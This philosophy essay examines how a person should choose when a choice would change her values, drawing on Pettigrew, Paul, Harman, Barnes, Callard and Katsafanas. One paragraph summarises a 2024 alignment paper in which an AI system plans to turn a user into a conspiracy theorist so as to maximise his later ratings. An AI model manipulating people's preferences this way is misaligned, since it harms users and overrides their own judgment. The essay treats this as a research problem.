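We could try to end this regress by having each self repeatedly revise her opinion in light of the other's. Suppose that in each round the present Greenie gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and the saboteur's 0.1, while the saboteur gives the present Greenie's opinion 0.3 and her own 0.7. Their opinions will converge, and the present Greenie's starting opinion will determine three-quarters of the result. But if the saboteur gives the present Greenie's opinion a weight of only 0.02, the present Greenie's share drops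 to a sixth. The procedure does produce an answer, but a self gains influence over it by giving less weight to the other's opinion.

If the present self chooses the weight *w*, she can do so by her present values, which then have the authority that the average was supposed to divide between her present and future values. She may still give her future self some say, as most people do when they save for a pension without knowing exactly what they will want. But a saver usually expects her older self to want familiar things such as warmth and company, while Greenie's future self would want to do something that horrifies her now.

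### Setting the scale

The numbers in the table raise a second difficulty. A person's preferences determine how she ranks outcomes, and her preferences among gambles determine how the gaps between outcomes compare. They don't fix a zero or a unit, just as the temperature outside doesn't determine whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So we could double the converted Greenie's utilities, to 20 for staying and 24 for converting, without changing any of her preferences. The threshold for *w* would then rise from 0.25 to 0.4. Or we could keep her utility for staying at 10 and widen the gap so that her utility for converting was 24. Converting would then score 24 − 20*w*, and the threshold would be 0.7.

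With *w* at 0.5, Greenie should stay according to the first two scales but go according to the third. She cannot tell which scale is right from what she would choose before or after her conversion.

The saboteur will probably describe her new life in glowing terms, but this may not be good evidence for the higher number, because an enthusiastic person might use strong words for feelings that a reserved one would call pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that studies of how disabled people judge their own welfare suggest that such comparisons are difficult. Someone who adapts to losing her sight may report that her life is as good as before, either because it is or because she has changed what she means by a good life.

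Pettigrew proposes a "matching intervals solution", which tries to scale the utilities of different selves to one another. This should be possible if some difference matters equally to both selves. Suppose a month of toothache is exactly as bad for the saboteur as for the present Greenie. We could then use it as a common unit to measure how much each values the forests. But we would have to know that it was equally bad for both. If a woman has learned to despise comfort, the same choices could be explained by her minding toothache less than she used to, or by her minding it just as much and caring more about everything else.

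Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats future selves like third parties. Weighing preferences makes sense when Greenie divides a cake among her friends, but when she decides how to live, she wants to see the future as her own, and adding up utilities doesn't let her do that. The objection is strongest when she sees her future self as a stranger. Rebecca Chan applies a similar thought to Pascal's wager, in which a person tries to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. If faith would turn an atheist into someone else in the sense that matters to him, the happiness wouldn't be his, and self-interest would give him no reason to seek it.

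Research by Molouki and colleagues supports an earlier finding by Strohminger and Nichols that people consider moral character and personality most central to who they are. Psychologists have also found that people see a change as more drastic if it is for the worse or unwanted. This suggests that Greenie would think of the saboteur as someone else partly *because* she disapproves of her. If so, her feeling that the saboteur is a stranger isn't independent evidence that the saboteur's values should count for less.

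Pettigrew can reply that the stranger's preferences still matter. If Greenie knows that a woman with her memories and debts will have to live with the results of her decision, it would be callous to ignore what that woman wants. This seems right, but it makes his theory look more like a theory of fairness between Greenie's selves than of self-interest. Fairness to other people matters too, yet the average leaves out the workers unless one of her selves cares about them, and it counts the saboteur's enthusiasm in favour of creating a saboteur.

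### "I'll be glad I did it"

Parents often tell friends who are hesitating to have children that they will be glad if they do. Harman (2009) argues that this kind of reasoning is often bad even when the prediction is true and the gladness is reasonable. Her example is a teenage girl considering having a baby now instead of waiting until she is older. The girl reasons that if she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait.

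She is probably right about this. Most mothers love their children, and a mother who loves her son can hardly wish that she had waited and had a different child. She loves him, though, because he exists and she has brought him up. Her love gives her a new reason to be glad of him, but it doesn't show that having him at fifteen was better than waiting, for her or for any child she would have had. If she had waited, she would have loved another child and been just as glad of that decision.

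Harman's argument applies easily to Greenie. According to the table, she prefers converting by 12 to 10 if she converts, and staying by 10 to 4 if she doesn't. She will be glad whichever she does, so predicting that she will be glad supports both options. Someone who uses that prediction to justify one option has in effect set *w* at zero without noticing.

Some reasoning of this kind is still sound. A man who dreads the dentist can sensibly tell himself that he will be glad he went, because he already wants healthy teeth and his later relief will reflect something that was true when he made the appointment. How much future gladness counts as a reason depends on its source. If Greenie would be glad because she had learned that the activists were right about some fact she has wrong, that is a reason to listen to them. It is a much weaker reason if she would be glad because a year of comradeship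 had changed what she loves. She may be unable to separate the two, since the comradeship might also be what made her willing to look at the facts.

The same distinction matters when one person changes another. Cass Sunstein defends nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, partly by asking whether people approve of having been nudged. Paul and Sunstein have pointed out that this test often fails when the nudge changes what a person values. As Pettigrew explains, she will approve of the nudge afterwards, but only because it changed her values. Similarly, the ideal selves discussed earlier endorsed whatever procedure had produced them.

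Barnes defends the opposite response. She thinks a woman who doesn't want children can rationally refuse to have them even if she is sure that motherhood would change her and that she would be happy as a result. She can care about who she is now and not want to become someone with those other preferences. The man who feared becoming boring could have said the same. He already knew his friends were happy and wasn't mistaken about what would satisfy him later, but he didn't want to be satisfied by that kind of life.

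This seems a good defence of someone who likes her life, and it also supports the altruist who refused to read a novel because it would turn her into an egoist. But if people may always refuse to be changed, a bigot may refuse to meet the people he despises. We can object, without appealing to his future self, that he is protecting beliefs that are false, and that he presumably doesn't want to hold false beliefs. The woman who doesn't want children needn't be avoiding any truth. Barnes's argument therefore works best when a person already understands what she is turning down, which brings back Paul's question of how far she can understand it.

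Refusing has a drawback that Barnes's defence doesn't remove. If Greenie may reject any change in her values because it conflicts with the ones she has now, she has to regard it as luck that she didn't do the same when she was younger. At fourteen, for example, she might have refused to become someone who preferred forests to horses.

### Choosing a worldview

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) describe people who choose a *worldview*, which then shapes how they judge their experiences. In their model, someone considering a new worldview judges what she would do if she adopted it partly by her current worldview and partly by the new one. The proofs published with the article give the current worldview a weight of λ and the new one 1 − λ, just as we used *w* and 1 − *w* for Greenie's selves.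 They call the trait that fixes these weights *mindset flexibility*.

The formula is nearly the same as Pettigrew's, but he uses the weights to set how much each self should count, whereas Bernheim and colleagues use them to explain what people do. In their model, a rigid person isn't making a mistake. If Greenie's λ were above 0.25, the first table would lead us to predict that she stays at home, but it wouldn't show that she is right to.

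Suppose someone could adopt a worldview that would make her happier than her present one whatever she did. Bernheim and colleagues show that, on their assumptions, she ends up adopting it even if she gives her current worldview most of the weight, because she can move to it gradually.

Suppose Greenie now values campaigning at 10 and a comfortable life at 2. If she became more contented, she would value campaigning at 11 and comfort at 12. She gives equal weight to her current outlook and the one she is considering, and she looks only one step ahead.

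- If she switched to the contented outlook at once, she would give up campaigning. This scores ½ × 12 + ½ × 2, or 7, so she prefers to stay as she is, at 10.
- She could instead adopt a mixture, eight-ninths contented and one-ninth her old self. Campaigning and comfort would then be worth the same to her, about 10.9, so she could carry on campaigning and enjoy it more. This scores about 10.4, and she accepts.
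- From the mixed outlook, going the whole way scores ½ × 12 + ½ × 10.9, or about 11.4. This beats staying with the mixture, at 10.9, so she accepts this too and stops campaigning.

Greenie originally rejected this result, but each step toward it seemed an improvement to the person she was when she took it. People fall in love in much the same way. No single step, such as a smile, coffee or dinner, transforms anyone, but decades later the couple may share a life they could never have imagined. In the model, though, Greenie adopts each new outlook because it will be happier, whether or not it is wiser. If the theory describes people well, some of them may therefore be drifting into complacency.

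Computer scientists have met the same problem in designing AI systems that act on what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, draw on Parfit and cite Pettigrew's book. In one example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed he rates each further step at +100, so a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will change him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They compare eight objectives for such a system and find that each either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious. The strictest permits a change only if every self the person might become thinks it at least as good as being left alone. That rule would never let Greenie join the activists, or let the man who might become boring take that risk.

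Carroll and colleagues also observe that influencing Bob can look desirable if we keep his ratings the same but change the story. We could suppose, for instance, that he hates his first piano lessons, then comes to love music and wouldn't want to give it up. Most of us would approve of his teacher but not of the conspiracy website, although Bob's ratings are the same in both cases. Greenie therefore can't decide about her year with the activists only by asking how much each of her selves would like the result. She also needs to know how the year would change her, and whether she would learn to see something or just get used to it.

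## Aspiration: working towards values one does not yet have

If Greenie learned to see something new during a year with the activists, the change in her values would be partly her own work. Galen Strawson's argument about responsibility seems to rule this out. He has stated it in many ways, as Klemick notes in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Greenie does what she does because of the way she is.
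2. So she is ultimately responsible for what she does only if she is ultimately responsible for the way she is.
3. She is responsible for the way she is only if she chose to be that way, using principles of choice that she already had.
4. She would then have to be responsible for having those principles, so she must have chosen them too, using still earlier principles.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so Greenie isn't ultimately responsible for anything.

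Many people would reject the second step, because we blame a cruel man without first asking whether he chose his character. But the third and fourth steps are a problem even for someone who doesn't care about blame, because they suggest that Greenie can't have chosen every standard she uses to shape herself. Mortimer raises a similar worry about philosophers who prize self-made commitments, since the ways we shape ourselves ultimately come from preferences we owe to arbitrary circumstances.

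Callard sets moral responsibility aside and asks whether a person can give herself new values. Suppose Greenie loves rivers and despises publicity, then finds that only a publicity campaign will save her local river. If she comes to value publicity because she loves rivers more than she despises it, she has only worked out what her old values required. If nothing about her favoured giving up her dislike rather than the river, and she dropped the dislike on a whim, she has a new value but didn't give it to herself.

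Theories of self-change often describe only the first kind of case. Jean Hampton admired an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. Callard remarks on how little he had to learn. He resisted social pressure and did what he wanted, but he already saw what was good about clowning when the story starts. Callard also denies that people acquire a value just by concluding that they ought to have it. A feminist may decide that her other values commit her to caring about political campaigning and still be indifferent to it.

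### Learning to love music

Callard's main example is a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to love it. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music. She promises herself chocolate if she keeps listening, pinches herself to stay awake, and arranges to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she won't slip off to a film. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class. She is an *aspirant*, someone who works to acquire a value she only partly understands.

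No single decision turns Jane into a music lover. In a review of *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that Callard takes the same view of parenthood. People who decide to have children watch other people's children and imagine having their own, in fits and starts, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is only part of a longer change. If this is right, Paul and Ullmann-Margalit put too much weight on the moment of decision.

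Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she said that she listens because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard argues that Jane acts on a *proleptic* reason, a single reason with two sides. One side, such as the grade or the chocolate, appeals to her as she is now, and the other reflects what will move the person she is trying to be. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone who acts on such a reason knows that her appreciation of the value is defective and feels the need to improve it.

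This answers the dilemma only if Jane's efforts have some rational connection with the love of music she ends up with. Callard finds the connection by reversing the normative dependence that most theories assume between a person's earlier and later selves. One thing depends *normatively* on another when standards apply to the first because they apply to the second. Some Kantians think, for example, that a good action gets its worth from the intention behind it, while some Aristotelians think the reverse. Raz compares taking up a goal to making a promise, which the later self has to live up to. Callard thinks that an aspirant's earlier self has to live up to the later one.

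She can then meet two requirements that seemed to conflict:

- *Continuity*: there must be some relation of normative dependence between the two selves, or the change is an accident.
- *Novelty*: the later self must have some value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values, or the person has created nothing.

If the later self's values had to depend on the earlier self's, nobody could acquire values that were both new and not accidental. But Jane's love of music is new, since it doesn't follow from anything she valued before, and it isn't accidental, since she was trying to acquire it and her efforts succeed or fail by a standard she will properly understand only once she loves music.

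Philosophers often compare a person revising her values to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. Callard accepts the comparison, but points out that the sailors need not keep the old design. They could turn a rowing boat into a trireme without going ashore.

If her account works, it undermines the fourth premise of the general argument, that a choice is circular when the ideal supplies the standard. Jane acts on an inkling of what a music lover hears, hears a little more, and corrects her idea of what she was after. So although her ideal does supply her standard, she does more than judge the ideal by that standard.

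Aspiration differs from *ambition*, in which a person already understands the goal and only has to reach it. A summary of Callard's book by the blogger thiagovscoelho (2023) gives money and social status as typical objects of ambition. Greenie would be ambitious if she took a course in marine biology for the salary, and aspiring if she took it because a day on a research ship gave her a sense of something worth knowing, though she might attend the same lectures and work equally hard in either case. If she enrolled for the salary and came to love the subject anyway, she would have acquired a new value without aspiring to it. Ambition doesn't raise the problem of self-creation, because the ambitious person can judge her progress by what she already values.

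### Whether Jane needs a special kind of reason

Katsafanas agrees that people do what Jane does, but doesn't think we need a new kind of reason to explain it. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He also wanted to enjoy the running itself. He made himself run, it became easier, and he came to love it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, although those reasons changed.

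Callard anticipates part of this objection. If we explain each of Jane's actions separately, by the chocolate or the grade, the change in her values looks like a side effect rather than her goal. But Katsafanas *was* trying to become someone who enjoyed running, so this reply doesn't apply to his example. Callard could say that he was only cultivating himself, as people do when they join a gym because they already value their health. But that doesn't explain why he also came to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. His case seems to be partly cultivation and partly discovery, which suggests the line between developing an old value and acquiring a new one is less sharp than the dilemma requires.

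Katsafanas also questions the idea of a reason with two sides. A skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he wants to win. Mentioning only the first desire would misdescribe him, since someone who only wanted difficulty could tie his shoes together. The two desires combine into a desire for tough but beatable opponents, which nobody finds mysterious.

His last objection is that people rarely understand their goals fully. A man who argues with a friend about who is at fault may not notice his own jealousy, but he is still arguing intentionally. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why.

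Callard distinguishes Jane's ignorance from having a merely vague goal. Someone who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided between a party and a quiet film still knows exactly why he is finishing his work in the afternoon. But Jane's uncertainty affects everything she does for the sake of the class. When she buys a bus pass to get there, she doesn't fully know why, because she doesn't fully know why she is going.

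This is a real difference, but Katsafanas seems right that Jane can have an ordinary reason to enrol. Wanting to understand what other people hear in a symphony is enough. But Callard's claim about dependence doesn't require a special kind of reason, since even if Jane enrols out of curiosity, her success depends on something she hasn't yet grasped.

Wolfson (2024) objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. This is a fair complaint about the example of Jane and her chocolate, since many people study music because they already enjoy some of it. But Callard also describes someone who happens to be in Osaka, where the food is exceptional. He becomes interested in it after his first meals there, and then works to develop that interest. He has a desire from the start but still has much to learn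 about what he desires.

### A self that may never exist

Jane might give up, or a bus might kill her on the way to class, and then the music lover who was supposed to supply her standard would never exist. Callard thinks that Jane's present desires cause her to go to class in the usual way, and that the later self supplies only the standard for judging those desires and has no effect on the past.

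This solves the problem of backward causation, but not the problem raised by the bus. If Jane's efforts made sense only because she eventually became a music lover, then a student who died in her first term would have acted without reason, while another who did the same things and lived would not. It would be better to say that Jane's standard comes from the person she is *trying* to become, whether or not she succeeds. But she could become a music lover who loves Bach, or one who finds Bach dull and prefers living composers. Her inkling may be too vague to determine which of them she is trying to be, which is the same problem Greenie had with her ideal selves.

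Samuel Scheffler and Matthew Boyle suggest to Callard a simpler view, on which Jane is responding to the value of the music and not to her future self. On this view, the music is already valuable, so it wouldn't matter if she never finished the course. Callard replies that pinching oneself at a concert is usually a sign of *not* appreciating the music. Jane's pinching counts as a response to the music's value only because she is learning to listen without it, so we can't make sense of it without mentioning the listener she is trying to become.

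This seems right about how we make sense of the pinching, but it doesn't follow that the later self makes music worth learning to love. We recognise a child's wobbling as practice because we know what riding a bicycle is like, but that doesn't tell us whether riding is worth learning. Someone who believes in independent values can therefore accept most of Callard's account and add that the value of music is the standard for both of Jane's selves. A subjectivist can't add this, so he has to explain which of the possible later selves has authority, and why.

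Horne agrees with Callard that people can create themselves, but he explains this differently. His dissertation, *Living with ourselves, together* (2023), criticises a recent and prominent solution to the problem. He presumably means Callard's, since his later article, *Indirect evaluative voluntarism* (2024), defines self-creation much as she does, as self-directed value-acquisition. His own proposal, indirect evaluative voluntarism, already appears in the dissertation, and he argues that it also explains how people can be responsible for acquiring both evaluative and non-evaluative beliefs.

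Philosophers usually say that someone has indirect control over a belief if she can't adopt it at will but can do things that lead to it. Greenie can't simply decide to believe that it is raining, but she can look out of the window. Similarly, she can't decide to find marine biology worthwhile, but she can spend a summer on a research ship and see what she comes to think. This kind of view doesn't require a future self with authority over the present one. But Greenie would still need a reason to choose the ship over the activists' camp, and Strawson could ask where that reason came from.

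### Aspirants and converts

A recruit to a cult may have much the same experience as Jane. She meets people who seem to have something she lacks, and she works at exercises whose point she can't yet see. When she is bored or doubtful, she takes it as a sign of how far she still has to go. Years later, she says she had no idea at the start how much the teaching would come to mean to her.

Callard does let other people help judge whether an aspirant should continue. In a passage from her book quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she says that it can become appropriate to tell someone to try harder, or that it isn't working and she should give up. The people who can judge this have the relevant expertise and know the aspirant well. Jane's teacher might tell her, kindly and correctly, that opera isn't for her. But the recruit will turn to senior members of the cult, who will tell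 her to try harder. We can deny that they are experts only if we already think there is nothing in their teaching to be an expert in.

Another difference, which may be more useful, is how much the learner comes to depend on her helper. Callard observes that a patient can leave medicine to her doctor, but Jane can't leave the appreciation of music to her teacher. Like a child learning to ride a bicycle, she needs her helper less and less. Many cults want their members to become more dependent, and keep them away from anyone who might disagree. So before Greenie joins the activists, she could ask whether members visit their families, read the group's critics and leave when they want to.

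These questions would show whether the recruit was free to learn, but not whether the value she was being taught was real. The saboteur might welcome argument and be delighted when newcomers no longer needed her, but she would still be teaching them to blow up power stations. Callard describes aspiration as learning, and a realist can say that nobody learns to see a value that isn't there, so the recruit only seems to be learning. A subjectivist has to ask what the recruit's ideal selves would value, and the self who completed the training will probably be grateful for it.

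This problem is easy to overlook because, as Katsafanas notes, Callard's aspirants all have clear models to follow. They want to become music lovers, doctors or parents, which most readers already think are good things to be.

Some aspirations turn out to be naive or misguided, as Justin White points out in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023). His main example suggests why aspirants find this hard to judge. Samantha has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't in the wrong, but in a tense moment she may still feel the situation calls for an apology. White distinguishes how she now thinks of herself from the older identity that continues to shape how the world looks to her. If she backslides, she isn't necessarily deceiving herself about wanting to change.

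But Samantha's urge to apologise could also be a sign that she was right to be conciliatory. Greenie's horror at her first sight of explosives could be left over from a timid upbringing, or it could be the best reason she has to go home. If she treats every doubt as a remnant of her old self, nothing she feels at the camp can show her that she has made a mistake. She has to use her present values to criticise her aspiration, as well as the other way round, and Callard's reversal seems to give her present values less authority than that.

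### Two aspirations at once

Jane has already settled on music. Greenie has an inkling of what the biologist she could become sees in a coral reef, and of what the saboteur she could become finds in her comrades and their cause. The biologist would consider every weekend at the camp a distraction, while the saboteur would consider the biology course an evasion. Each later self provides a standard for judging the steps that lead to her, but Greenie wants to know which steps to take.

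According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, Callard illustrates aspiration with Plato's Alcibiades, who is badly torn between the political career he is committed to and his desire for the wisdom that Socrates offers. If he aspires to that wisdom, he has a direction, because he is trying to leave one outlook and acquire the other. Greenie is drawn towards two new outlooks and doesn't regard either as the one to leave behind.

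Callard comes closest to this problem when she discusses Sartre's student. On Bratman's view, the student could commit himself to his mother even though his values didn't settle the choice. Callard answers that if he already cared deeply about both his mother and his country, choosing between them develops a value he had rather than creating a new one, and we would need to look further back to see how he acquired it. This is a good reply to anyone who offers the student's decision as an example of self-creation, but it doesn't help the student decide.

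Her account does make Greenie's choice less abrupt. Greenie can take a term of biology, go to some of the activists' meetings, and learn more about what attracts her to each. She may discover that she mainly wanted the company, which she could find just as well on a research ship. But the order she tried them in could affect the result, as it could when she met her ideal selves one after another. And if both lives became more attractive as she understood them better, she would be at least as torn as when she began.
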